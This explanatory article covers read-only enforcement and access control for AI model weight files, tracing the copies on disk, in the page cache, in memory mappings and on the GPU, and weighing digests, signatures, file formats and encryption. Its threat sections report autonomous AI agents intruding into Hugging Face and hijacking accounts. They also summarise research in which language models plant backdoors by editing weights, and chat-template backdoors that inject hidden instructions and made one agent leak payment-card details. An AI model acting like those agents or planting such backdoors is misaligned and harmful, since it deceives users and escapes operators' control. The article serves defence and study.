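# Read-only enforcement and access control for AI model weight files

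## What happens to a model file when it is loaded?

A stored AI model is one or more large files of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model computes from any given input. Anyone who can copy the files has the model, and changing them can change how it behaves. Access control for weight files restricts who can copy or change them, and read-only enforcement is the part that blocks changes.

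A program cannot compute with a model's weights while they are on disk, so loading the model copies them into memory, usually more than once. Different components control access to the different copies. For example, a model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each is stored as a 16 GB file. Its contents pass through the operating system's memory and the program's memory before reaching the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. When loading finishes, four copies may exist at once, including the file on disk.

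### The file on disk

When people call a model read-only, they usually mean the copy on disk. File formats differ, but safetensors, a widely used format from the company Hugging Face, is a simple example. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a header that lists each tensor (a named array of weights) with its shape, number type and position, and a flat body that holds the numbers. The body contains no program code. A loader, the code that makes a model file's tensors available to a program, can read the header alone and then fetch only the tensors it needs.

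Any program can write to this copy if it runs under a user account with write permission on the file. The kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, disks and other programs, checks this permission when a program opens the file and can refuse access. Someone can bypass this check by removing the drive and attaching it to another computer.

### The operating system's copy

When a program reads the file, the kernel puts the data in the page cache, an area of main memory that holds the contents of recently used files. This lets later reads avoid slow disk access, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*. Ordinary reads, ordinary writes and memory mapping all go through this cache, according to the same documentation's *Page Cache*, although a program can ask to bypass it. If the machine has enough memory, one full read of the example file leaves a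 second 16 GB copy in memory.

Writes also go through the cache. The kernel changes the cached copy, marks the altered part as "dirty" and updates the disk later. Until then, the disk and the cache differ, and an ordinary read returns the cached version. Programs without special privileges can change the cache only through the kernel, so the kernel can again block the change.

The kernel also discards cached data when memory runs short, since it can read the same data from the disk again. It may therefore read part of a "loaded" model from the disk an hour after the program started. If somebody has bypassed the operating system and altered the data on the drive in the meantime, the kernel will read the altered data.

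### Pages, and a write that fails

The kernel manages memory in pages, the smallest blocks for which a processor can set read or write permission. A page is commonly 4 KB, but some systems use 16 KB. The example file fills 3,906,250 pages of 4 KB, each holding 2,048 weights.

Each program uses its own virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps page tables that translate them into physical addresses. Each page table entry holds the physical location of a page and a few permission bits. The processor consults these entries when the program accesses memory, and it keeps a small cache of recent translations to make this fast.

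When a program tries to overwrite a weight on a page marked read-only in its page table, the processor blocks the write and raises a page fault, which pauses the program and runs a routine in the kernel. If the kernel finds that the program has no right to write there, it leaves the weight unchanged and sends the program a segmentation fault signal. This usually ends the program, according to *Page Tables* in the Linux kernel documentation.

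A read-only memory page enforces a rule against changes, because a forbidden write fails whether or not the program's author knew of the rule. A team that names its file "final" only declares such a rule. Careful colleagues will comply, but a program with write permission can alter the file as easily as one named "draft". Declarations can still prevent accidental damage, most of which comes from people who would have complied had they known, but they don't stop someone who means to do harm.

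Page permissions have limits of their own:

- They apply to whole pages. If one tensor ends and another begins within the same 4 KB, the processor cannot protect one and leave the other open.
- They belong to one program's page table. Another program may have write access to the very same physical page.
- They bind the program and not the kernel, which maintains the tables and can change them. A program can often ask the kernel to make its own pages writable again, so a read-only page is a better guard against bugs than against hostile code already running inside the program.

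### Copying the file into a program, or mapping it

A program can access the weights in two ways. In the older method, it allocates 16 GB of its own memory and has the kernel copy the weights there from the page cache. Main memory then holds the weights twice, using 32 GB in all. The program can normally modify its own copy regardless of the file's permissions, because those changes don't affect the file.

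Memory mapping avoids the second copy. The kernel points the program's page table at pages in the page cache, so the file's contents appear at addresses in the program's memory. The kernel does not have to read all 16 GB at once. When the program accesses a page that is not yet in memory, a page fault occurs, the kernel fetches the page, and the program continues.

The Linux manual page *mmap(2)* describes two separate choices for a memory mapping. The first determines what the program may do with the mapped pages, such as read or write them. The second makes the mapping either private or shared, which determines where permitted writes go.

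- In a read-only mapping, any attempt to write produces the segmentation fault described above. A read-only mapping can be private or shared.
- In a writable private mapping, the program's first write to a page causes a page fault, but this time the kernel makes a separate copy of the page for that program and lets the write go ahead there. The file does not change, and other programs do not see the new value. Changing a single 2-byte weight costs one extra 4 KB page.
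- In a writable shared mapping, a write changes the cached page itself. Other programs that share the mapping see the change, and the kernel eventually carries it through to the disk.

The kernel allows a writable shared mapping only if the program has opened the file for both reading and writing, but a writable private mapping needs only read access. A program without permission to change the model file can therefore still change the weights it computes with, and its answers to users may change while the file on disk stays the same. This counts as a breach if the read-only rule was meant to guarantee the model's behaviour, but not if it was meant only to preserve the file for others.

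PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, offers the same choice through a single setting in *torch.from_file*. When sharing is on, PyTorch writes all changes to the tensor to the file; otherwise, the tensor can change without changing the file.

### Ten programs and one cached copy

People who run models on their own computers adopted mapping for speed and memory savings, not security. One example is llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, which switched from ordinary reading to mapping. Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, reported that models then loaded 100 times faster and used half as much memory. The halving is consistent with the arithmetic above, since mapping removes one of the two copies in main memory. The copies made by ordinary reading also competed with the page cache for space, which pushed the file out of the cache and slowed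 the next start.

The change required a new file format. A program can use a mapped file without further copying only if the bytes on disk are already arranged as the program needs them in memory. For the larger models, the old format had split each tensor across several files, and mapping works in whole pages, which are too coarse to join the pieces. The project therefore rewrote its conversion tools to reassemble the tensors once, in advance.

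Mapping saves more memory as more programs load the same file. Ten programs that each read the example file into their own memory need 160 GB, plus 16 GB for the page cache. If they map the file instead, they can all use the same 16 GB of cached pages, because one physical page can appear in many page tables. Each program still needs its own page table, but that takes only roughly 31 MB if each entry is 8 bytes and covers 4 KB.

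Ten programs can safely share one in-memory copy of a model file's pages as long as none of them can change that copy. Read-only mappings prevent all ten from writing to the pages. With writable private mappings, a program that changes a page gets its own copy, and the other nine keep using the original. With writable shared mappings, one faulty program can corrupt the weights for all ten, and eventually the file itself.

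### The copy on the GPU

A GPU on a separate card has its own memory, and the weights have to get there before it can use them at full speed. In PyTorch's file-mapping function, only tensors in the main processor's memory can be backed by a file, so weights on the GPU are a further copy, with no link back to the file. (Some laptops and phones have a single memory that both processors use, and software for them can sometimes skip this step.)

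After the transfer, the file's permissions and the main processor's page tables no longer control what happens to the 16 GB of weights in GPU memory. The program that loaded the weights can overwrite them by sending new data or by running code on the GPU. Only the GPU's driver and the GPU's own page tables can now block a write. The program may then free its copy in main memory, and the copy in the page cache may remain until the kernel reclaims the space.

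### Why read-only on one copy says little about the rest

A change to one copy spreads to some of the others but not all, as the following table shows for the example file.

| Where the write lands | File on disk | Other programs that map the file | Weights already on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page cache, through an ordinary write or a shared mapping | Changes when the kernel updates the disk | Shared mappings show the change; for private mappings Linux leaves the result unspecified | No change |
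| A page copied for one private mapping | No change | No change | No change, unless the program sends that page to the GPU afterwards |
| GPU memory | No change | No change | Changes |

A private mapping hides a program's writes from other programs, but despite the name, it does not reliably isolate the program from changes they make to the file. If another program alters the file after it is mapped, the first program may read either the old weights or the new ones, and *mmap(2)* does not specify which.

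A read-only mapping likewise restricts only the program that holds it, so another program that opened the file for writing can still change it. Linux once had an option that let a program make other programs' writes to a mapped file fail. Attackers could use it to block legitimate work, and the kernel now ignores it. Shortening the file can also cause harm, because a program that then accesses a mapped page beyond the new end receives an error signal.

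### Integrity, confidentiality and fingerprints

These write permissions all protect integrity. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*, and most of them mean that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. A few refer to changes that are both unauthorised and *undetected*. The distinction matters in practice because a read-only page prevents a change, while other tools allow the change but make sure that someone finds out.

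Confidentiality, as NIST's *confidentiality* entry defines it, means that sensitive information does not reach unauthorised parties. Read-only enforcement does not protect confidentiality, because a program with a perfectly enforced read-only mapping can still read all 16 GB of the model file and send the data elsewhere.

The basic tool for detecting changes is the digest, a short value that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest even for a whole model. Changing one bit of the data results in what NIST's *message digest* entry calls "a completely different message digest". A digest covers only the bytes it was computed from, as they were at that moment, so a digest of the file on disk is no evidence about the copy on the GPU.

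A digest does not show who produced it, and an intruder who replaces the file may be able to replace the published digest too. A digital signature addresses both problems because the signer computes it from the digest with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, so signing a model does not stop anyone from reading it.

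Computing a digest of a whole file requires reading all of it, but the kernel fetches pages one by one. A Merkle tree lets the kernel check each page separately. NIST's *Merkle tree* entry describes data hashed and combined until a single root digest represents all of it. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* gives a practical case in which the file is split into 4 KB blocks, each with its own SHA-256 digest. These digests are packed 128 to a block, and the new blocks are hashed in the same way until one block remains, whose digest is the root. For the example file, the tree takes up about 126 MB. To check one block against a trusted root, the kernel computes five digests over about 20 KB of data, and it can do this each time a page arrives from the disk.

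## Who could alter or copy the weights, and what would they gain?

An attacker who can read any copy of the weights can steal the model. Write access lets an attacker degrade the model's output or add a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a particular word.

Theft matters only if the weights are secret. Anybody can download an open-weight model, so stealing a copy gains nothing, but tampering still matters because users want the version the developer released. A company that sells access to a secret model has to worry about both. A thief gets the model without paying for its expensive training and can run it without the company's monitoring or usage limits.

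### Where each attacker starts

Tampering can happen before the user has the file. Google's post announcing a library for signing models describes one team training a large model, a second training it further for a particular task (fine-tuning), and a third building it into an application. The teams may belong to different companies, and they share files through model hubs, which are sites that host models for download. An attacker can publish a bad model on a hub or hijack an honest publisher's account. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also considers an insider who alters the model after training but before publication, so that the genuine publisher releases the altered file under its own name.

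After downloading a model's weights, an operator may keep the file in a cloud storage bucket from which many servers load it. Someone who can write to the bucket can alter the model on all of these servers without access to any of them, because each one will load the altered file the next time it starts. Changing the weights in one server's GPU memory affects only that server, and the change is lost when the program reloads the weights.

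On a shared machine, the kernel's permission checks decide whether another user can copy or change the weight file, although flaws in the page cache have sometimes let users change data they only had permission to read. On a shared GPU, the driver and page tables are meant to keep customers out of each other's memory, but Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, can break this separation. An administrator or cloud host controls the kernel and can therefore bypass ordinary file permissions.

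Hostile code may also run inside the program that serves the model, perhaps brought in by a software package. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory attack in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. A digest of the file on disk would not reveal the change. They argue that security tools built to watch the main processor also miss this kind of change. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a tool for detecting it, so the claim about competing tools needs independent testing.

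Some damage is accidental. A faulty program can write to a shared mapping, and a failing disk can return wrong data. The effect of one wrong bit depends heavily on its position. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte number type, a single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 0.504 or into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The first error would probably have no visible effect, while the second could ruin the model's output. Neither is likely to produce a useful backdoor, which requires a coordinated change to several weights.

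| Who or what | Copy within reach | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher or hijacked account on a model hub | The file, before users download it | Degraded output or hidden behaviour in every later download; theft if the account holds private models |
| Insider between training and publication | The original file | Hidden behaviour under the real publisher's name; theft |
| Someone with write access to a storage bucket | The file that servers load | Degraded output or hidden behaviour on every server that reloads; theft if they can also read |
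| Another user on the same machine | The file and the page cache, as far as the kernel's checks allow | Theft if the file is readable; degraded output or hidden behaviour if it is writable or the kernel has a flaw |
| Hostile code inside the serving program | The program's memory and the GPU copy | Degraded output, hidden behaviour or theft |
| Another tenant on the same GPU | GPU memory, if the separation fails | Mainly degraded output; theft if the failure allows reading |
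| Administrator or cloud host | Every copy, unless special hardware protects it | Degraded output, hidden behaviour or theft |
| Someone with physical access | The drive, and perhaps the memory | Theft if the drive is unencrypted; degraded output or hidden behaviour if they alter it and put it back |
| Faulty program or disk | The page cache or the file | Degraded output, or a model that fails to load |

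### Small edits that ordinary tests miss

Users complain about degraded output, so it tends to attract attention. Hidden behaviour is more dangerous if an attacker can add it without lowering the scores people use to judge a model.

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023), produced for the company Mithril Security, was an early demonstration of tampering with model weights. Huynh and Hardouin took GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, and used an existing method for editing single facts to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is fairly weak evidence that such edits are hard to detect, since that benchmark is unlikely to include questions about moon landings. Detection is difficult, though, because nobody can test every fact a model might be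 asked for.

Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not disclose the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicised what it had done. Hugging Face's account controls had worked as designed, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, but they don't protect a user who misreads the name.

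A backdoor with an obscure trigger is harder to find than a planted falsehood, which anyone can discover by asking the right question. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that making such a backdoor no longer takes an expert. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an inexpensive DeepSeek language model edit the weights of three small open models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. They gave the editing model a description of the desired backdoor and some labelled reviews, but no training tools and no advice on which weights to change. The edited models were supposed to classify film and business reviews correctly except when a certain symbol followed the prompt, when they should call positive reviews negative.

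Across 18 runs, the trigger symbol flipped 99.2% of positive reviews of the kind used during editing and 97.6% of the other kind. Before editing, it flipped at most 5.1% of them. An average run took 16.5 minutes on one consumer GPU and cost $1.74 in fees. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, although one edited model lost 6.25 points on a set of mathematics problems.

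The smallest edit changed 6,144 weights in Llama-3.2-1B, or 0.0005% of the model. At 2 bytes per weight, that is 12 KB in a file of about 2.5 GB. It worked on at least 99.8% of the positive reviews in both test sets and left the model's answers to ordinary reviews unchanged. Most of the other edits changed far more weights, such as 22 million in the 3-billion-parameter model, but changed each one only slightly.

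Even when side effects occur, overall accuracy can hide them. In the Llama models, errors on ordinary positive reviews from the unfamiliar source rose by 0.73 points while errors on negative ones fell by 0.55, so total accuracy dropped by only 0.09. Liu and colleagues recommend counting the two kinds of error separately and testing inputs that resemble the trigger. That helps an auditor who already has some idea of the trigger, but the trigger may be the hardest thing to guess in practice.

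*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) restricted its editing models more tightly. They could not run the target model at all and saw no examples of its task. One target was a Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct model that the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 of its weights, about 0.02%, after which the model labelled as sport all 1,710 test articles that contained the trigger word. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Planting the same backdoor by the older method, training on poisoned data, changed nearly every weight and lowered accuracy to 94.02%.

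Only Astra succeeded on all three target models. The other four editing models succeeded on the simplest target, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where Astra needed to change six weights. Both studies used small models and narrow classification tasks, so they don't establish that an equally small edit could plant a complicated behaviour in a frontier model. Both also assume the attacker can already write to the weights. Read-only enforcement still matters because it can deny the attacker that access, and even the six-weight edit would change the file's digest.

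Users who discover a backdoor too late have limited options. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), fine-tuning on the defender's own data left the attack working 99% of the time. An automated repair that relied on a clean reference fixed 14 of 17 backdoored models with little harm to their ordinary performance. If a clean copy of the same model exists, reloading it is simpler and more certain to work.

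### Changing behaviour while every weight stays the same

A model's behaviour also depends on files that contain no weights. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model receives, so changing its table gives the model different input for the same sentence. Configuration files can set how the runtime chooses each next word. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends one signed list covering all of a model's files, not just the weights.

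An attacker can gain more precise control by altering the chat template. This is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training, marking which words come from the user and which from the operator. The runtime executes it for every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered templates so that a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction. The model treated the instruction as the operator's and usually followed it.

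The tests covered 18 models from seven families. When the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Using the altered template without the trigger, or the trigger with the original template, changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average. In another test, a web-browsing agent bought goods with a payment card. In all four triggered trials, it sent the card details to the researchers' stand-in for an attacker and still completed the purchase, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. The attack was less reliable on some models. On one benchmark for agents, it succeeded in 19% of triggered cases with Qwen3-8B, compared with 69% with GPT-OSS-20B. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness, with the added instruction placed before either the user's message or the operator's.

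Fogel and colleagues worked with GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. A digest of the weights alone would match the original exactly. A digest of the whole file would not, but often there is no official value to compare it with, because volunteers make many of the ready-to-run GGUF files by quantising a developer's release, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. (Some attacks exploit that conversion too.)

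The researchers uploaded several of the altered files to Hugging Face, where they passed every automated scan, and later removed them. Those scanners look for malware and for files that run harmful code on loading, but a poisoned template uses only ordinary template features. Comparing the template with the developer's own version would reveal the addition, but would also flag the many legitimate changes organisations make. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, and neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

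### Altered weights in a live service

PoisonGPT and the template attacks were demonstrations, but at least one live service has run altered weights without its customers' knowledge. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports a disclosure by Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models. An unauthorised party replaced the model behind the company's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash service on 8 November 2026, and the replacement ran until 10 November. It was a publicly available version modified to reduce or remove refusals. The intruder did not change the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration.

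In Prime Intellect's tests, the substitute refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks but matched the original on two capability benchmarks. An operator who monitored only capability would have had no warning. The intruder also needed no skill in editing weights, since they could use a model that somebody else had already modified. Comparing the weights with a trusted digest at loading would probably have caught the swap, unless the intruder also disabled the check.

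Attackers have also reached Hugging Face, the hub from which many services obtain their models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion by autonomous AI agents into part of its production systems. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Reuters later reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (The Straits Times) that agents from OpenAI had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe the company's servers. The researchers who examined the May activity found no evidence that it led to a breach.

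Hugging Face found no evidence that the July intruders had tampered with public models, but this doesn't prove that they lacked write access. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same point about the company's similar finding on software packages.

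## How can a model file say which of its parts may change?

Program files have long recorded which of their parts may change. Linux stores compiled programs in ELF (Executable and Linkable Format), which divides a file into segments, such as one for instructions and one for variables. Each segment has read, write and execute flags, which Linux turns into memory page permissions when it loads the program. Safetensors, GGUF and PyTorch checkpoints, the three most common formats for sharing language model weights, have no such flags. Some other formats mark changeable parts, but mainly to make the runtime faster.

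### What the flags in a program file do

An ELF file has a table that lists each segment's position and size in the file, its address and size in memory, its alignment and its permission flags. According to Xinuos' *Program Loading*, a chapter of the ELF specification, a missing flag denies that kind of access. Processors differ in the permissions they can express, so a system may grant more access than the flags specify, but it must never make a segment writable unless its write flag is set. A segment flagged as execute-only may therefore be readable, so the flags protect a segment from being changed more reliably than from being read.

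Some parts of a program need to change once, during loading, when the loader fills in addresses that were unknown until then. This step is called relocation. The Linux Foundation's list of segment types for Linux includes one for data that the system may make read-only after relocation. A flag for model weights would similarly need to mean "read-only once loading has finished" rather than "never written", because some loaders convert or rearrange the weights before using them.

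ELF files can also contain notes, which hold free-form information from a vendor. The specification does not define what a note's contents mean, and other programs may or may not check them. A model file can hold plenty of such information, but it has no equivalent of the flags that every conforming ELF loader must obey.

### Safetensors and GGUF

A safetensors file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* lists only a number type, shape and position for each tensor, and Safetensors' source file *tensor.rs* defines no other fields.

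Somebody could add a fourth field called "read_only", but it would have no effect. The code does not reject unfamiliar fields, so it would load the tensor as usual and leave the new field out if it saved the tensor again. The header also has an optional section for text labels. Hugging Face's *Torch API* describes these labels as "purely informative", with no effect on loading. (Encrypted extensions of safetensors, such as CryptoTensors, do add access rules.)

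The safetensors library enforces rules about layout. The first tensor must start at the beginning of the data, each later one must start where the previous one ends, and the last must end at the end of the file. Each tensor's length must match its shape and number type. The ban on gaps prevents a file from also being valid in a second format. These checks don't cover the values of the weights, so a file with altered weights passes them.

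GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, has a longer header. According to the format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file starts with an identifying marker, a version number and counts of the tensors and metadata items. The metadata comes next, followed by one entry per tensor and then the weights. Each entry contains the tensor's name, number of dimensions, size in each dimension, number type and position, but has no field for permissions.

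GGUF metadata can hold numbers, true-or-false values, text and lists, and anyone may define new keys. A developer could add a key that declares certain tensors read-only, and the file would still be valid. Existing loaders would ignore the key and treat those tensors like any others. The standard licence key similarly states what people may do with the model but does not enforce those terms.

### Two tensors that share the same numbers

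A PyTorch checkpoint is normally an uncompressed ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists its contents:

- *data.pkl* describes the objects that the user saved, including the tensors.
- A folder called *data* contains the weights, with a separate file for each block of numbers.
- *byteorder* records the order in which the saving machine stored the bytes of each number.
- *version* holds a version number.

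This layout has no write flag either. By default, PyTorch saves a CRC32 checksum for each file in the archive. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters the weights on purpose can compute a new one.

In a PyTorch file, a usable read-only flag would have to apply to a storage, which is PyTorch's name for a block of numbers that several tensors can share. In an example from the documentation, one tensor contains the numbers 1 to 9, and another contains only the even numbers among them. If a program saves both, loads them and doubles the even numbers, the first tensor changes too. If each tensor had its own flag, one could be read-only while the other allowed writes to the same bytes. Safetensors avoids the problem because it does not allow tensors to overlap.

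Saving a tensor that shares storage can also reveal more than the user intended. If a program saves a five-number slice of a 999-number tensor, PyTorch writes all 999 numbers to the file. Somebody who meant to publish only a small part of a secret tensor could therefore publish all of it. Making an independent copy of the slice before saving it avoids this.

### Files that can run code during loading

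The file *data.pkl* is a more serious obstacle to access control than the missing flag. It uses pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calls to functions named in the file. An unrestricted pickle reader makes these calls, so whoever wrote the file can run code on any machine that loads it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives this risk as the reason the company created safetensors.

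Code that runs during loading can defeat any declaration in the same file. Even if a future version of the checkpoint format let developers mark every tensor as read-only, the loader would have to process *data.pkl* to find out which tensors exist, and hostile code in that file could run before the loader protected any memory pages. The code would have all the loading program's permissions, so only protections outside the program would still hold, such as a file permission that the program's user account cannot override.

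PyTorch reduces the risk with a restricted mode called *weights_only*, which became the default in version 2.6. In this mode, the pickle reader accepts only the functions and classes it needs to rebuild ordinary tensors and some simple types, and it cannot import other code. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. The user can then approve that function or class, or turn the restriction off.

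The error message warns users to do either only if they trust the file's source, but it also says that loading without the restriction "will likely succeed", which is tempting to someone who just wants the model to run. PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain whole model objects instead of only weights. An administrator can set an environment variable that forces the restricted mode on for every load, even if the program's code turns it off.

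The restricted mode has had at least one serious security flaw. In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which allowed a malicious checkpoint to run code even with *weights_only* turned on. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, but version 2.6 had already fixed it, so the mode was not vulnerable to this attack when it became the default. Careful users of older versions were the most misled, because they had turned the mode on themselves and thought it protected them.

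PyTorch still does not promise that the restricted mode is safe for untrusted files. A file can crash the loader or exhaust the machine's memory, and according to the documentation, memory corruption may also be possible. Even a file that loads properly can cause trouble later. For example, a tensor may contain positions that another part of the program uses without checking, which makes the program read or write outside the intended area of memory.

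### Formats that mark changeable parts

Many formats for running finished models store the computation along with the weights. A runtime can combine or rearrange weights in advance if they are guaranteed not to change, so several of these formats distinguish fixed parts from changeable ones. The five formats below differ in how they handle an attempt to change a fixed part, and the details vary between versions.

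In ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stored tensors are called initialisers. If an initialiser has the same name as one of the model's inputs, its value is only a default, and a program can supply a different value each time it runs the model. Otherwise, the initialiser is a constant. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running these files, returns an error if a program tries to supply a constant's value as an input. The program can still substitute its own tensor for a constant when it first sets up the model, so the distinction restricts callers only during a run. Early versions of ONNX required every initialiser to be an input as well, so the weights in old files may all be marked replaceable only because the format required it.

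Nvidia's TensorRT compiles a model into an "engine" for a particular type of GPU. The engine's weights are fixed unless the developer asks for a refittable engine, and newer versions let the developer choose which individual weights can be replaced. If a program tries to replace a weight that is not refittable through TensorRT, the request fails and the engine keeps the old value. This is partly because the compiler may have merged that weight with others, leaving no separate tensor to replace. The check covers only requests made through TensorRT, so it would not stop hostile code in the same program from overwriting the weights directly in GPU memory.

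Apple's Core ML can train part of a model on a user's device, for instance to adapt it to that person's handwriting. The developer marks the model as updatable and then marks the layers that training may change. An update fails if the model is not marked, and training does not change unmarked layers. A successful update produces a new version of the model, which the app saves separately from the original.

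LiteRT, Google's runtime for phones and small devices (formerly TensorFlow Lite), gives each tensor a true-or-false field that marks whether it is variable. Variable tensors keep their values from one run to the next, which suits models that process speech or other data in a continuous stream. Ordinary weights are constants. When LiteRT maps the model file itself, it uses a read-only mapping, so trying to write to these weights causes a segmentation fault. If an app instead loads the file into its own writable memory and passes that to LiteRT, the processor will not block the write.

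ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for similar devices, uses two fields to show whether a tensor may change. One points to stored data, and the other reserves working memory. A tensor with only stored data is a constant, while a tensor with both is a mutable buffer that starts from the stored value. ExecuTorch copies that value into working memory, so later changes do not affect the file. Constants stay in the loaded file data, and whether a write to them fails depends on how the app loaded the file.

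LiteRT and ExecuTorch come closest to the ELF model, since the processor can block writes to their constants. But this protection comes from mapping all the file data as read-only, and the changeable tensors are kept in separate memory. This works well for small buffers, but less well when a program needs to change a large tensor in place, because the tensor then takes up memory twice.

### When two tensors fall on the same page

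To protect some tensors in a mapped file and leave others writable, a loader has to set permissions on whole pages. Suppose a page is 4,096 bytes, tensor A ends at byte 10,000 and tensor B starts at byte 10,048, the next multiple of 64. A should be read-only and B should be writable. The page on which B begins runs from byte 8,192 to byte 12,287, so it also contains the end of A:

10,000 − 8,192 = 1,808 bytes

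Making B's first page writable therefore exposes the last 1,808 bytes of A, or 904 weights at 2 bytes each. That is a tiny fraction of a large model, but the smallest backdoor in Wang and colleagues' tests needed only six weights. The loader could instead keep the page read-only, but then the program could not change the first 2,240 bytes of B.

If B started at byte 12,288, the next page boundary, the two tensors would not share a page. This would waste 2,288 bytes and work only on machines with 4 KB pages. With 16 KB pages, the first page would run to byte 16,383 and contain the start of B and everything before it. B would have to start at byte 16,384, a page boundary on both kinds of machine.

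| Format | Normal alignment | Can each tensor start on its own page? |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Header padded to a multiple of 8 bytes; no gaps between tensors | Only if the tensor sizes happen to fit, or with filler tensors |
| GGUF | 32 bytes | Yes, because the file can specify any multiple of 8 |
| PyTorch checkpoint | 64 bytes | Yes, if the user raises the alignment setting when saving |

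Raising the alignment to 4,096 bytes would add at most about 1.2 MB to a GGUF file with 300 tensors, which is negligible for a 16 GB model.

Aligning tensors to pages is harder in safetensors, because its ban on gaps also rules out padding between tensors. A developer could insert filler tensors, but Hugging Face's function for loading a file into a model rejects unexpected tensor names by default. Many models would need little filler, though. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 2 bytes each takes up exactly 8,192 pages of 4 KB, and a list of 4,096 weights takes up two. If every tensor fills whole pages, a developer can align them all by adding spaces to the end of the header, which the format allows. On a machine with 16 KB pages, the list would fill only half a page, and the next tensor might start in the middle of that page.

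ELF files have the same problem. Steinberg (2007), in *Permission of overlapping segments*, asked the developers of widely used program-building tools how a loader should handle a file whose segments overlapped on a page. The instructions were supposed to be read-only, but writable data began 1,432 bytes into the same page. He asked whether the loader should combine the permissions, which would have made the instructions writable, or whether the layout was illegal.

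A model loader could avoid both the conflict and the padding by mapping the page that A and B share at two addresses, with different permissions. ELF loaders already do this when instructions and data share a page of the file. The program would read A through a read-only mapping and change B through a writable private mapping. The first write to B's opening page would create a separate copy of that page, including the end of A. A stray write could damage the copied part of A, but the program would never use that part, because it would read A at the other address.

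This method works with existing files as long as nobody needs to save the changes to B in the original file. Saving them there directly would require a shared mapping. Both addresses would then lead to the same physical page, so a stray write through B's mapping could change A itself.

### What enforceable flags would require

None of the safetensors, GGUF or PyTorch checkpoint formats provides all the features a loader would need to turn a file's flags into page permissions.

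- **Flags on blocks of bytes.** Each flag has to cover a definite range of the file. If two tensors share any bytes, they must also share a permission.
- **Page boundaries between different permissions.** Tensors with the same permission can share a page safely. ELF takes advantage of this by grouping many small sections into a few segments. A model file could likewise put all its read-only tensors first and all its changeable ones afterwards, with padding only between the two groups. The standard safetensors writer cannot do this at present, since it sorts tensors by number type and then by name.
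- **No write access by default.** As in ELF, a part without a write flag should be read-only. A loader that does not support the flags should also refuse the file, because ignoring them would leave every tensor writable. Raising the format's version number could achieve this if older loaders reject versions they don't recognise.
- **Weights that the program can use where they are.** If the loader converts the weights or copies them to a GPU, it has to protect the new copy separately.

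The flags would also need protection from tampering. Anyone who can edit the file can change a flag from read-only to writable, or change the weights without changing the flag. A loader cannot detect either change from the flag alone, so it would need a trusted digest or signature that covers both the header and the weights.

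## Can a model file carry its own access rules?

A model file can carry rules about who may load it, but those rules can't stop someone who is able to read the weights without following them. Encryption can make the rules enforceable if a separate service holds the key and releases it only to those who meet the conditions.

CryptoTensors, the extension of safetensors that Zhu and colleagues proposed in December 2025, works this way. It is meant for models that companies want to distribute but not publish, such as ones fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial records. Zhu and colleagues assume that an attacker has the whole file but no decryption keys, and that the key service is trustworthy. They do not cover how to protect that service or deliver keys safely.

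A public library, also called CryptoTensors, implements the paper's idea. Its source code shows which parts of the design work in practice, although version 0.2.3 differs from the paper in several ways.

### Four new fields and two levels of keys

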